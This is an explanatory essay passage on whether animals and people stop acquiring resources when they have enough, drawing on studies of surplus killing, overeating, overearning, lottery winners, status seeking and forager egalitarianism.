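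The monkeys' choice fits better. A monkey that chooses the order of three tasks can pick from six orders, which gives it about 2.6 bits of control, while a monkey that leaves the order to the computer has none. This is true even when the computer picks the monkey's favourite order, but in that case some of the monkeys stopped preferring to choose.

#### Players who collect useful objects

Brändle and colleagues (2023) tested whether people seek empowerment, using data from 29,493 players of the online game *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine them to make up to 720 objects. Some objects can't be used to make anything else, while others are ingredients for many more. The researchers compared the players' choices with models of what players might be trying to do. Players favoured combinations that were likely to work, and also those likely to produce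 objects from which they could make many others.

This tendency disappeared in a version of the game without recognisable objects. The players had apparently been using everyday knowledge to guess what would be useful later. That seems closer to reasoning about means than a built-in attraction would be.

Brändle and colleagues attribute the result to an intrinsic drive for empowerment. But a player with no interest in control could make the same choices, because the point of the game is to discover objects, and an object that leads to many others helps with that. Experimenters could separate the two explanations by asking players to make one particular object and checking whether they still collected versatile ingredients that were no use for making it.

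### How much is control worth to an animal?

In the tests of free choice, the animals gave up almost nothing to choose. When two options bring the same food at the same rate, even a very slight preference can decide between them. The method that Deaner and colleagues used to measure how much juice a look at a face was worth would work here too. An experimenter could reduce the food monkeys get when they choose their own order until they pick both symbols equally often, then repeat the test when they are hungrier.

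The sacrifice in contrafreeloading seems to be small. The rats that preferred to earn a pellet when it took two presses did not when it took ten. Eight hours without food weakened the preference for work in starlings and budgerigars, whereas a strong motive for control should persist after a missed meal. *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task* notes that nobody has reported contrafreeloading in wild animals, for whom food is rarely so easy to get.

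However, animals can still be motivated to work for food when they are full. Coburn and Tarte's rats from barren cages kept pressing the lever after having unlimited food for at least 25 days. Even a weak motive can take up much of an animal's day when its other needs are met.

These experiments offered only one lever or a handful of keys, so they don't show whether animals would keep wanting more control once they had some. A further experiment could let pigeons choose between three green keys and six, then between six and twelve. If pigeons like extra keys as insurance, the preference should fade quickly, because a fourth source of food would let the bird eat on less than one extra day in a thousand.

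## What happens when evolved drives meet new surroundings?

Pigeons prefer three keys to one even in a laboratory where no key ever fails. This may be an example of evolutionary mismatch, in which a drive that evolved in one environment is poorly suited to a different one. New surroundings often remove an external limit on an animal's behavior, such as scarcity or effort. If the animal still stops, it has an internal limit as well, but if it carries on, it may never have had one.

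Natural selection is unlikely to produce an internal limit that animals hardly ever reach. Suppose a stop signal saves an animal 10 units of wasted effort in a year of plenty, but the signal is imperfect, so in an ordinary year it makes the animal quit slightly too early and lose 1 unit. The signal is a net benefit only if more than one year in eleven is a year of plenty. An animal that almost always runs out of food or strength before reaching the limit doesn't need the signal.

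Excess can also have causes other than a missing signal. The cue that attracts the animal may no longer indicate anything useful, or the animal may have to take too much of one thing to get enough of another.

### Killing more than they can eat

In 1962 foxes killed 825 adult black-headed gulls and 1,100 young at Ravenglass in Cumberland, England, including 230 adults in a single night. The figures come from a review of Hans Kruuk's book on the colony, printed beside Des Forges's *Birds of Prey, by Philip Brown*. Kruuk described such cases as "surplus killing". In his definition, which Stuart quotes in *The incidence of surplus killing by Panthera pardus and Felis caracal*, the killer, its young and its group eat none of the carcass, although they could and they usually eat that kind of prey. Spotted hyenas sometimes come close to this. A group of up to 19 once killed 82 Thomson's gazelles,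 badly injured 27 more and ate only 16% of them.

Kruuk (1972), in *Surplus killing by carnivores*, argued that a full stomach stops a carnivore from searching and hunting, but not from catching and killing prey that is right in front of it. Normally that is enough, because a fox that isn't hunting rarely meets a gull that sits still. On very dark nights, however, the gulls barely tried to escape. Snow can have the same effect. Two wolves in Sweden killed 40 reindeer in two weeks, eight of them on a night of heavy snowfall, and the tracks suggested that most had not tried to get away, according to the International Wolf Center's *What is surplus killing, and why do wolves do it?*

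If Kruuk was right, a well-fed predator that doesn't have to search should keep killing. Van Hemel and Myer tested this in *Satiation of mouse killing by rats in an operant situation* (1970). They chose eight rats that killed mice quickly and reliably, gave them unlimited food in their home cages, and taught them to press a key for a live mouse. They removed each body within about a minute, so the rats had little chance to eat it. On average, the rats killed more than 30 mice before going 15 minutes without pressing the key, and about as many again a day later. Four rats that stayed in the apparatus for ten hours killed between 32 and 57 mice before their first long pause, then an average of 41 more in bursts between sleeping, feeding and grooming.

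So a rat's urge to kill does fade with killing, but only after it has killed far more mice than it can eat. The experiment doesn't show how rats behave in general, only those that readily kill mice, since 16 of the 36 rats that Van Hemel and Myer first tested killed none.

Some apparent waste is food that the predator would have eaten later. Of 104 leopard attacks on livestock that Stuart collected in South Africa, 76 killed two or more animals, and one killed 51 sheep and lambs, mostly in pens or against fences. But leopards usually hide carcasses and return to them even after the meat has rotted, unless people hunting the leopards keep them away. *Fishing behavior in the red fox* describes a male fox that killed many spawning carp without eating them at once, probably to store them for his mate and pups.

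At least 961 Magellanic penguins died on two Argentine islets in the 2025–26 breeding season. *Surplus Killing of Magellanic Penguins Spheniscus magellanicus by Puma* (Hombre, Arias and colleagues, 2026) attributes the deaths to pumas that walked across at low tide. The penguins had bites to the neck, and the pumas had eaten little or nothing. Storage is a less likely explanation here. Rangers saw one puma there, emaciated and with a broken leg. If that animal did much of the killing, it left meat it badly needed, which suggests that its drive to kill was partly separate from hunger. But other pumas may have taken part. The crossing had also been open in earlier seasons without comparable killing, so easy prey can't be the whole explanation.

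Many predators don't kill to excess even when they can. Omnivorous rodents don't, according to *Killing behaviors in rodents* (d'Isa, Bebas and colleagues, 2026), although carnivorous grasshopper mice killed all 40 crickets that experimenters gave them one after another and ate only the first six or seven. In *When carnivores are "full and lazy"*, Jeschke (2007) compared kill rates with energy needs in 16 species of birds and mammals and estimated that the animals reached satiation 88% of the time on average. Wild carnivores may therefore often not hunt when they have time to, as Kruuk's explanation would predict.

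### Labradors and the second sausage

Pet dogs live beside more food than they could eat, and their owners decide how much of it they get. Labradors are especially prone to obesity. In *A Deletion in the Canine POMC Gene Is Associated with Weight*, Raffan, Dennis and colleagues (2016) found that this is partly because some Labradors lack 14 letters of DNA in POMC, a gene the brain uses to make several signals that affect appetite. Among 310 pet Labradors, each copy of the deletion was associated with an extra 1.9 kg of weight and an approximately 10% higher food motivation score, based on owners' answers.

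About 22% of British Labradors carry at least one copy of the deletion, compared with about three-quarters of a group of assistance dogs kept for breeding. Trainers reward puppies with food, so Raffan and colleagues suggest that people have been choosing dogs with the deletion because they are easier to train. A strong appetite may have become an advantage because people control the dogs' food.

Later experiments suggest that the deletion makes dogs want food more between meals and need less of it, with no clear effect on when they feel full. In *Low resting metabolic rate and increased hunger due to β-MSH and β-endorphin*, Dittmann, Lakatos and colleagues (2024) showed Labradors a sausage three hours after a meal, then sealed it in a plastic box with holes. Dogs with one copy of the deletion spent longer biting, pawing and watching the box. But when the experimenters offered canned food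 every 20 minutes until the dogs stopped finishing it or brought it back up, dogs with and without the deletion ate similar amounts. In a related breed, dogs with two copies used about 25% less energy at rest.

After a night without food, the ordinary Labradors ate on average twice the energy they needed for a day, and nine of the 16 stopped only when they vomited or regurgitated. *Kill Frequencies in Terrestrial Mammalian Carnivores* suggests this may be because an animal adapted to gorging every few days never feels its stomach stretch enough to signal fullness when it gets a meal every day. Such an animal does have a limit, but the limit suits a large kill followed by several days without food, and most owners stop feeding their dogs long before that point.

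### Giant eggs and bottomless holes

The ethologist Tinbergen and his colleagues found that an oystercatcher would try to sit on an artificial egg several times the size of its own rather than a real one. Ethologists use the term "supernormal stimulus" for an exaggerated cue that works better than the natural one. If larger eggs are usually healthier, preferring the larger of two eggs serves the bird well, and the preference needs no upper limit as long as oystercatchers don't lay giant eggs. In Western Australia, Gwynne and Rentz (1983) saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with brown beer bottles, which resemble a very large female in colour and texture.

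Rich food may affect rats in a similar way. In *Dietary obesity in adult rats*, Sclafani and Springer (1976) gave rats supermarket foods such as biscuits, cheese and chocolate as well as their usual chow. These rats gained more than three times as much weight as rats that had only chow. The rats on chow could also eat as much as they liked, so unlimited food alone did not cause the extra weight gain.

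Variety may matter as well as taste. A rat that has had enough cheese may still want a biscuit, an effect called specific satiety. Dentistry Today reports that rats on a mixed "cafeteria diet" of snacks ate about 30% more calories than rats on high-fat or high-sugar diets, though the diets differed in more than variety.

Rats fattened on rich food could still limit how much they ate. In *Persistent obesity in rats following a period of consumption*, rats went back to chow after 90 days on rich mixed food. They ate less than normal at first, then the same amount as rats that had never been fat, but they stayed heavy. In another study, rats lost weight quickly when supermarket food was taken away, and gained it back even faster when the food returned. Both results look more like the simulated animal whose weight settles above its set point because the food is so palatable than like an animal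 that eats whatever it can get.

A separate experiment weakened the link between sweetness and energy. Some rats got their sweet taste from glucose, which has calories, while others often tasted saccharin, which has none. The saccharin group ate more calories, gained more weight and were worse at eating less after a rich meal. The rats' own experience had made the cue unreliable, so mismatch can arise within a lifetime.

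Storing can go wrong in the same way. UC ANR's *Woodpeckers fact sheet updated* notes that acorn woodpeckers wedge acorns into holes in trees, and also in buildings, fence posts and utility poles. In Sonoma County, California, a pest controller opened the wall of a house and found about 700 pounds of acorns, or more than 60,000 at 5 grams each. Mossburg's *700 pounds of acorns found stuffed by woodpeckers inside walls* attributes them to a pair of these birds. According to NBC Bay Area's *Woodpeckers' 700-Pound Stash of Acorns Found Within Walls at North Bay Home*, acorns that the pair put in the chimney fell into a cavity behind the walls.

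A bird that simply fills empty holes will stop once every hole in its tree has an acorn in it, but the hole in the house never filled. A researcher quoted in The Growling Wolverine's *700 Lbs of Acorns Found in California Home* described the instinct to fit an acorn in a hole as "pretty strong". Nobody watched these birds or knows how many years they took, so the case can't show how they decided to continue. But the acorns were useless to them, and a bird storing food to eat should have noticed that it never got any back.

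### Overeating to get enough protein

An animal with one appetite for energy could stop eating when it had enough energy. But if it also has a separate appetite for protein, it may have to keep going. Simpson and Raubenheimer, who study nutrition in insects and other animals, proposed in 2005 that this "protein leverage" contributes to human obesity. If an animal eats until it gets P calories of protein, and protein makes up a share f of the calories in its food, its total intake is

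$$E = \frac{P}{f}$$

Suppose a person needs 300 calories of protein a day. They can get it from 2,000 calories of food that is 15% protein, but they need 3,000 calories if the food is 10% protein. On the second diet they eat 1,000 surplus calories, even though they stop eating as soon as they have enough protein.

Locusts do something similar. When they can choose between two foods with different proportions of protein and carbohydrate, they eat enough of each to keep their intake of both nutrients fairly constant. When their only food is low in protein, they eat more carbohydrate and less protein than they would choose, and get fatter. Desert locusts, which eat many kinds of plants, accept a larger excess than migratory locusts, which mostly eat grasses, possibly because desert locusts are more likely to find a food later that corrects the imbalance.

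How much an animal overeats should therefore depend on how much each imbalance counts. Take Keramati and Gutkin's distance formula with both constants set to 2, and suppose the targets are 300 calories of protein and 1,700 of everything else, and the food is 10% protein. If a missing calorie of protein counts the same as a surplus calorie of anything else, the best intake is about 1,900 calories, slightly less than the usual 2,000. If it counts ten times as much, the best intake is about 2,500. Only an animal that ignored everything except protein would eat the 3,000 calories needed to reach the protein target.

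People also seem to compromise, though experiments have given different results about how. Gosby and colleagues (2011) gave 22 lean people menus that were 10%, 15% or 25% protein but similar in taste and variety, for four days each. The participants ate 12% more calories on the 10% menu than on the 15% one, mainly from savoury snacks. They would have needed to eat 50% more to get the same amount of protein, so they still got about a quarter less. They didn't eat less on the 25% menu. Martens and colleagues (2013) found almost the reverse in 79 people over 12 days. Their participants ate less on a 30% protein diet than on a 15% one, but no more on a 5% one.

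Critics have also questioned how much of human obesity protein leverage could explain. Simpson and Raubenheimer pointed out that protein fell from about 14% to 12.5% of the American food supply between 1961 and 2000. With full leverage, people would have eaten 12% more to compensate. But the food supply includes food that people throw away, and the measured effect is much weaker. In a 2019 experiment by Hall and colleagues, people ate about 500 more calories a day on ultra-processed food than on unprocessed food, but almost the same amount of protein. Leverage predicts this pattern, but the two diets differed so little in their share of protein that Hall and colleagues thought leverage could account for at most half of the increase. Leverage can't fully explain the supermarket rats' overeating either, because they always had chow and could have eaten more of it if they were short of protein.

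Still, the locusts show that an animal can take too much of a resource without having an unlimited appetite for anything. This kind of excess should disappear if the animal gets the nutrient it lacks, which in the locusts' case is protein. Cutting the supply of the surplus nutrient would leave them even shorter of protein.

### When fear falls short

New surroundings can also leave a drive too weak. Animals on islands without predators often become tame, because fleeing from harmless things takes time away from feeding, and selection no longer favours animals that flee. Moseby (2018) describes the same problem in mammals that conservationists protect on islands and in other predator-free areas. Isolation keeps these mammals safe at first, but they become much worse at avoiding predators.

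Weaker fear can be mistaken for a stronger appetite. Unlike the hungry mouse that hid from an owl, a mouse from an island without owls might keep feeding in full view of one, and so collect more food without being any hungrier.

Prey that did not evolve alongside a predator may be easy for it to catch. Short (2002), in *Surplus killing by introduced predators in Australia*, collected cases of foxes killing large numbers of native animals, some of them on islands that foxes had only just reached. Where predator and prey evolved together, such killings often depend on bad weather, a sudden abundance of young or the predator's need to store food. The fox killings did not seem to depend on any of these. The likelier cause was that the prey had no effective defence against foxes. Short found no such cases involving feral cats, and those involving dingoes were mostly attacks on livestock.

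Prey may recover some of their caution, though perhaps slowly. *When Does an Alien Become a Native Species?* (Carthey and Banks, 2012) reports that a vulnerable native mammal now recognises and responds to dingoes, which people brought to Australia about 4,000 years ago. Foxes arrived at least 3,500 years later, so prey there have had much less time to adapt to them.

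## Do people stop acquiring when they have enough?

Workers in industrial economies can earn far more than they need to survive, so effort no longer limits them the way it limits a squirrel in cone season. If people have an internal limit on how much they want to acquire, these workers should be reaching it. But it is hard to tell from long working hours whether someone is earning more than they need, because they may be saving for retirement, an emergency or their children.

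### Earning chocolate to leave on the table

In *Overearning*, the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment that removed these reasons. Participants listened to piano music and could press a key to interrupt it with a short, unpleasant noise, like wood being sawn. High earners got a chocolate for every 20 noises, and low earners got one for every 120. Both groups could eat their chocolates afterwards, but they knew from the start that they couldn't take any home.

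The high earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate only 4.3, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why You’re Working Too Hard* (2013). The low earners earned 2.5. A separate group of people who heard the procedure described thought about four chocolates was the right number. A high earner could have earned four by listening to 80 noises, but the average high earner listened to about 215.

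Hsee and colleagues call this "mindless accumulation", meaning that people work until they are tired rather than until they have enough. They report that people worked about the same amount whatever the rate of pay. The averages suggest that the rate made some difference. Low earners averaged 2.5 chocolates, which took about 300 noises. High earners were paid six times as much per noise and did less work, but still more than two-thirds as much as low earners.

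Some surplus would have been sensible. Someone unsure how much chocolate they will want should earn a little more than the likely amount, just as an animal should store more than an average winter's food. In another experiment, though, a surplus did harm, because participants had to get through all the jokes they earned in three minutes, and every extra joke left less time to enjoy the others. The best number was about 6.6. Participants earned 11.3 on average, but those who were first asked how many they wanted earned 6.9 and were happier at the end. So people could work out roughly how much was enough, but most didn't without a prompt.

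The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* describes a further experiment in which participants earned a chocolate for every ten noises they made. On reaching 12 chocolates, some participants learned from the computer that they could earn no more, although they could keep making the noise. They worked less than participants without a cap and felt happier. They clearly did not enjoy the noise for its own sake, whereas some contrafreeloading animals may enjoy the work.

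The participants had little to do except press the key or listen to music, and some may have thought that the experimenters wanted them to press it. *When enough is not enough* (2020) found overearning again, especially in people who scored high on a measure of greed. A follow-up survey suggested that greedy people cared more about wealth, but did not suggest that they minded the work less. Experience seems to reduce overearning, since the 2020 participants did less of it when they came back for a second session, though they did not stop. Someone who has been paid a salary for 20 years has had much more practice, and Hsee says only that the results might apply to real jobs.

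His team suggests that overearning is a holdover from times when people could rarely gather more than they needed, which would make it a case of evolutionary mismatch. This is a plausible guess, but the experiments don't test it.

### How much money do people say they want?

Economics textbooks often state that human wants are unlimited. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people to imagine their absolutely ideal life and choose how much money they would have in it. They presented the amounts as prizes in hypothetical lotteries with equal odds, so that people wouldn't choose small amounts because they pictured the long hours or crimes needed to get large ones. The prizes increased tenfold at each step, from $10,000 to $100 billion, enough at the time to make the winner the richest person in the world.

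The share of people who chose the top prize ranged from 8% to 39% across countries. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. The United States was an exception: most people there wanted the equivalent of at least €95 million, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service.

The larger prize took no more effort to win and was just as likely, but most people turned it down. However, no real money was at stake, and people may have wanted to sound modest. They may also have thought that $100 billion would attract kidnappers and requests for money. In that case, they were avoiding those problems and might still have had uses for the money.

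Even if we take the answers literally, $10 million is far more than most people will ever have, so a person with that limit would spend their whole life behaving almost exactly like someone with no limit.

Some of the people who chose $100 billion did not plan to spend it on luxuries. Bain (2022), in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, reports an inconsistency in what they said.

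People who chose the top prize were more likely than others to say they would use it to help people. That goal could take up almost any amount of money, so wanting $100 billion isn't necessarily greedy. But these people did not rate helping others as more important to them than the rest did, and they tended to value power and success.

Some economists replied that better evidence for insatiable wants already existed. A large American survey between 1975 and 1991 had asked people which of ten goods, such as a second car or a holiday home, they had and which they wanted. The economist Richard Easterlin concluded that people always wanted about two more goods than they owned, even as their incomes rose. Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the answers of all 11,865 participants and found that about a third had no unfulfilled wants, and that people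 with higher incomes had fewer on average.

A person who already owns all ten goods may still want an eleventh, so Bain and Bongiorno also looked at broader survey questions. Only about half of the participants said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. Bain's *Is modern economics built on a lie?* quotes a journal editor as saying that very few economists believe in literal insatiability.

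### What lottery winners do

Lotteries let researchers study what people do after receiving money, instead of relying on what they say in surveys. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) compared winners of large prizes in Sweden with similar players who had won little or nothing in the same draw. Many were players only because they held savings accounts that paid prizes instead of interest, as half of all Swedes did in the late 1980s.

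A prize of 1 million kronor (about $140,000, or roughly five years' average earnings) reduced the winner's yearly earnings by about 5.5%. The fall began almost at once and lasted more than ten years. For each million kronor won, winners worked 1.3 fewer hours per week, and the share with a job fell by about 2 percentage points. They were no more likely to change employer or occupation.

Americans reduced their earnings more. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2024) used the tax records of about 90,000 working-age people who won at least $30,000, and compared them with people who won later. The researchers spread each prize over the winner's remaining years to estimate how much it added to yearly income. For each extra dollar of yearly income, households earned about 50 cents less. This saved them 10 cents in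 tax, so their spending rose by 60 cents.

People who won more money in lotteries earned less, so human acquisition responds at least in part to what people already have. Squirrels with more old cones in their larders did not harvest fewer new ones, even though old cones are a little like lottery winnings in that neither took any work that year.

Most of the prizes were too small to show whether people stop when they have enough. The median American prize came to about $44,000 per adult after tax, or $1,900 a year for life. Winners of less than $300,000 cut their yearly earnings by more than $5.50 for every $100 they won, and winners of over $1 million by less than $1. But as Golosov and colleagues point out, earnings can't fall below zero, so someone who has already left work can't cut them further, however large the prize. The smaller cut per $100 therefore doesn't show that winners of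 large prizes were less willing to stop working.

Earnings measure how much work people will do for money, not how much money they want. A lottery winner who quits work might still be delighted to win again. That would be a case of bounded capability, because the winner still welcomes more money but no longer finds it worth the time to earn. Other winners may keep working because they like the job, their colleagues or being a doctor. The survey of ideal lives comes closer to measuring the motive itself, but it didn't involve real money, as the lotteries did.

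### Does wellbeing level off with income?

If extra money stopped making people feel better, we might expect them to stop wanting it. In 2010 Kahneman and Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income but flattened somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. Killingsworth found no such plateau. In *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021), he analysed 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed adults, whose phones had asked them at various moments how they felt. Happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income:

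$$W = a + b \ln Y$$

Here W is wellbeing, Y is income, and a and b are constants. Each doubling of income goes with the same increase in wellbeing, so going from $200,000 to $400,000 is associated with the same increase as going from $20,000 to $40,000. The line never becomes flat, but an extra dollar at $200,000 goes with a tenth of the increase it does at $20,000.

The two sides then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Mellers as arbiter. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, concluded that the plateau exists but only among the least happy 20% of people. Even this limited plateau may not exist. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objected that the three had taken the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study and fitted separate lines on either side of it. The lines didn't have to meet, and among the unhappiest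 people they implied a sudden jump in happiness at $100,000. When Arslan let the data determine the shape of the curve, he found no strong evidence of flattening in any group, although the data included few people with incomes above $200,000.

Killingsworth later compared the same American workers with two groups of very wealthy people from earlier studies. One group had assets between $3 million and $7.9 million, according to CBS News, and the other came from the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. On a seven-point scale, people with low incomes rated their life satisfaction just above 4, and the wealthy groups rated theirs close to 6. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the gap in satisfaction between the wealthy and people with middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between people with middle and low incomes. The comparison covers only life satisfaction because the wealthy groups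 had not reported their feelings from moment to moment.

These are correlations, and cheerful people may find it easier to earn money. Lottery studies also help with this problem. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being*, found that large prizes made Swedish winners more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, though the effect on their happiness was smaller.

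Even if more money always makes people a little happier, that wouldn't explain why they keep accumulating it. By the formula above, each additional $1,000 adds less happiness than the last, while another evening at the office takes just as much time away from friends and sleep. Someone who was trying to be happy would eventually stop working late. People also don't reliably pursue what makes them happy, as the participants with too many jokes found.

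Part of the benefit of a high income may also come from having more than other people. Yu and Chen (2016), in *Income and Well-Being*, studied 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties. Higher absolute and relative income were both associated with less negative emotion, but only higher relative income was associated with more positive emotion. If this is right, a rich person can be happier than a poor one, but making everyone richer would increase the happiness of both much less than that difference suggests.

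### Money as a tool and as a drug

Money is about as general-purpose as a resource can be. *Money as Tool, Money as Drug* (Lea and Webley, 2006) sets out two accounts of why people want it.

According to the tool account, people want money only for what they can exchange it for, which is instrumental reasoning. A person should therefore lose interest in money once they have no further use for what it buys, though this could take a long time because money buys so many things.

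According to the drug account, money, like nicotine, acts on human motivation without serving the function that the motivation evolved for. Nicotine does this chemically, while money would do it through perception and thought, by engaging older tendencies. Lea and Webley suggest that these may include an instinct for trade and a love of playing with objects.

They argue that the tool account can't explain everything people do with money. For example, people become attached to particular coins and notes and resent it when these are replaced, though the new ones buy just as much. Many would be offended if a dinner guest left cash instead of a bottle of wine, although cash is more useful. People also respond to the number on a payslip, not just to what it buys. A 2% raise when prices rise by 4% leaves a worker about as badly off as a 2% pay cut when prices are steady, but it tends to feel better.

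The drug account is hard to test, because almost any odd behaviour with money could count as evidence for it. Some of these examples have other explanations. A dinner guest who offers cash treats the host like a restaurant owner, so the offence may have more to do with friendship than with money. Ordinary learning could also make money attractive in itself, much as a bottle cap may have become attractive to ravens that had traded it for food. This learned attraction would fall between the two accounts, because it begins with what money buys but can continue without it.

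The tool and drug accounts of money differ most over when people should stop acquiring it. If money is a tool, people should stop seeking it once they have everything else they want. If it is a drug, meeting those wants may make no difference. Money in a bank, like food stored in a burrow, isn't eaten, so accumulating it doesn't naturally make a person feel full.

The evidence so far suggests that the tool account and the drug account are both partly right. Lottery winners work less when they have more money, as the tool account predicts. The chocolate experiment fits the drug account better, but it didn't involve money. People who keep earning long after they have bought everything they want may still be using money as a tool, for some purpose other than buying things.

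### Why status is hard to have enough of

One such thing is status, which Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) define as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that a person receives from others. Animals, by contrast, can gain dominance rank by force, such as biting. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* reviews evidence that people with more status in their groups tend to have better wellbeing and health, that people work to gain status and react strongly when they might lose it, and that these patterns hold across many cultures. It concludes that people want status for itself as well as for what it brings.

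Nobody seems to have tested whether animals will give something up for rank alone, but researchers have run roughly this test on people. In *Status as a Valued Resource*, Huberman, Loch and Önçüler (2004) found that players in a game gave up some of their expected winnings for a better chance of being publicly recognized as a winner, although the recognition brought them no money.

It is hard to have enough status because status is relative, like the position two animals compete for. If everyone in an office gets a $10,000 raise, they can all buy more, but their pay ranking stays the same.

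In *Is More Always Better?*, Solnick and Hemenway (1998) tried to measure how much relative position matters to people. They asked students and staff at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 and other people $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 and other people $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half their income to earn more than others.

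Few of them made the same choice about holidays. Most would rather have four weeks' holiday when others had eight than two weeks when others had one. Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2007) found similarly that people in Sweden cared a lot about how their income and cars compared with other people's, but much less about how their free time compared. This could lead people to work too much even if they would all prefer shorter hours. Working an extra evening can move one person ahead of others, but if everyone does it, they all lose the evening and nobody moves ahead.

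These choices were hypothetical, and half the participants in the Harvard study preferred the larger income. *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) used real money. Players could give up some of their own winnings to destroy some of each other's, and most did. The richest players lost the most. That looks like Verner's spite, but some players had received an unfair advantage earlier in the game, so the others may have been objecting to the unfairness rather than to being behind.

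Getting status doesn't seem to reduce the desire for it. In *The Possession of High Status Strengthens the Status Motive* (2020), Anderson, Hildreth and Sharps report that people randomly assigned to a high-status position wanted status more than those assigned to a low one, which resembles the winner effect in mice. But in *The Origins of Deference* (2012), Anderson, Willer and colleagues found that people preferred a lower position in a group when they thought they had less to contribute to it.

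A desire for status leads to accumulating wealth only where wealth earns respect. In some societies it does the opposite.

### Foragers who keep very little

In *Egalitarian Societies*, the anthropologist Woodburn (1982) described several hunting and gathering peoples, including the Hadza of northern Tanzania, as having "immediate-return" economies. They usually eat food the day they get it or within a few days, and store little. In "delayed-return" economies, people put work into things that benefit them later, such as boats, large nets, herds, fields or stores of food, and they need rules about who owns these things.

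This is partly because people have little opportunity to accumulate things. Those who often move camp have to carry whatever they own, and meat soon rots in the heat. But people also have to give up some of what they could keep, because of custom. A Hadza hunter who kills a large animal has to share it with the rest of the camp. In Woodburn's account, the men also spent a lot of time gambling for arrows, knives and other possessions. Anyone who won a lot came under pressure to keep playing, so the goods kept passing from one man to another.

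The !Kung of the Kalahari made fun of successful hunters. When the anthropologist Richard Lee gave them a huge ox for a Christmas feast in the 1960s, they complained for days that it was a bag of bones. They later explained that they always belittled a large kill, because a young man who brings home a lot of meat may start to think of himself as a chief.

*Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, 1993) collects cases of this kind from 48 small-scale societies. When someone tried to dominate the others, they criticised him, laughed at him, ignored his orders or moved away, and in extreme cases killed him. Boehm argued that these societies are equal because the followers join forces to dominate anyone who would lead them, not because nobody wants power.

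If so, the foragers' equality is mostly a case of bounded capability, since people wouldn't need to keep putting would-be leaders in their place if there were none. But we can't infer how common ambition is from a custom of mockery, because a camp might need it for only one man in 20. The custom also concerns power and prestige more than possessions.

*The Transformation of the Kalahari !Kung* (Yellen, 1990) describes a group that had begun to settle down, keep animals and earn money. They came to share less, and some of them hoarded goods such as beads in metal trunks. This is what we would expect if sharing had been holding back a desire to keep things. But the !Kung also had more to buy, a place to keep it, and less need to rely on their neighbours in a bad season, so several constraints had disappeared together.

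#### What parents can pass on

Storage also allows wealth to build up over generations. Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues (2009) measured this in 21 societies of hunter-gatherers, small-scale gardeners, herders and farmers, in *Intergenerational Wealth Transmission and the Dynamics of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies*. They counted material wealth such as land and livestock, "embodied" wealth such as strength and skill, and "relational" wealth such as food-sharing partners.

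For each kind of wealth, they estimated how closely children's wealth followed their parents'. The average was 0.37 for material wealth, 0.19 for relational wealth and 0.12 for embodied wealth. A figure of 0.37 means that if one family has 10% more than another, its children will have about 3.7% more on average. The children of a man with four times the typical herd can expect about 1.7 times the typical herd, while the children of a hypothetical man with four times the typical skill could expect about 1.2 times the typical skill.

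Material wealth matters more to herders and farmers than to hunter-gatherers. When the researchers weighted each kind of wealth by its importance in each society, their measure of how closely children's wealth followed their parents' was about 0.43 for herders and 0.36 for farmers, but only 0.19 for hunter-gatherers and 0.18 for gardeners. Wealth was also much more unequal among herders and farmers. Gardeners grow crops but resemble hunter-gatherers in both respects, so growing food was not enough to produce large inherited differences. Those differences appeared where families owned something scarce and lasting, such as good land or cattle, and could leave it to their children.

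The study measured what people had and passed on, not what they wanted. A Hadza hunter and a cattle herder could want wealth equally and still end up with very different amounts, because a herd can grow, unlike the meat from a hunt. Today's foragers are also an imperfect guide to how all humans once lived, since many trade with farmers or live on land that farmers didn't want.

Some foragers did accumulate. On the northwest coast of North America, people caught huge numbers of salmon each year and dried or smoked them for the winter. They grew almost no crops, but they had slaves and hereditary nobles. A chief might spend years collecting blankets, food and other valuables, with the help of his relatives, until he had far more than his household could use. Then he invited his rivals to a feast, called a potlatch, and gave it all away.

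## Why has no animal species expanded without limit?

Apart from our own, no species has come close to taking over the world. No animal tries to spread its species that widely, whereas a chief who spent years collecting blankets for a potlatch knew what he wanted them for. The members of a species may want no more food, space or young than they have, or they may want more and be unable to get it.

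The fact that a population has stopped expanding doesn't show whether its animals have stopped seeking more resources. Leaving migration aside, a population stops growing when deaths match births. Two islands could each have 1,000 deer for decades for different reasons. On one, wolves kill most of the fawns, and the deer eat their fill and rest for half the day. On the other, the deer search for food all day and many starve each winter.

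Growth is equally poor evidence of what animals want. Suppose each pair of birds wants one territory and raises four young that survive to breed. The population doubles every generation, so ten pairs become more than ten billion after 30 generations, although no pair ever wanted a second territory. Even a plant can expand this way. *Different bacterial and viral pathogens trigger distinct immune responses* describes how a North American water-weed appeared in Scotland in 1842, spread until parts of the Thames were impassable, and then disappeared from many British waterways within 15 years.

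### Are idle animals satisfied?

An animal that always wanted more would have little reason to rest. In 1980 the zoologist Joan Herbers compared records of how much time animals spend looking for food, and noticed that many species seemed to spend most of their time doing nothing. *Life in the Slow Lane* (Sims, 1993) reports that even shrews, which have a reputation for constant hunger, forage for about a fifth of the time and rest for 68% of it.

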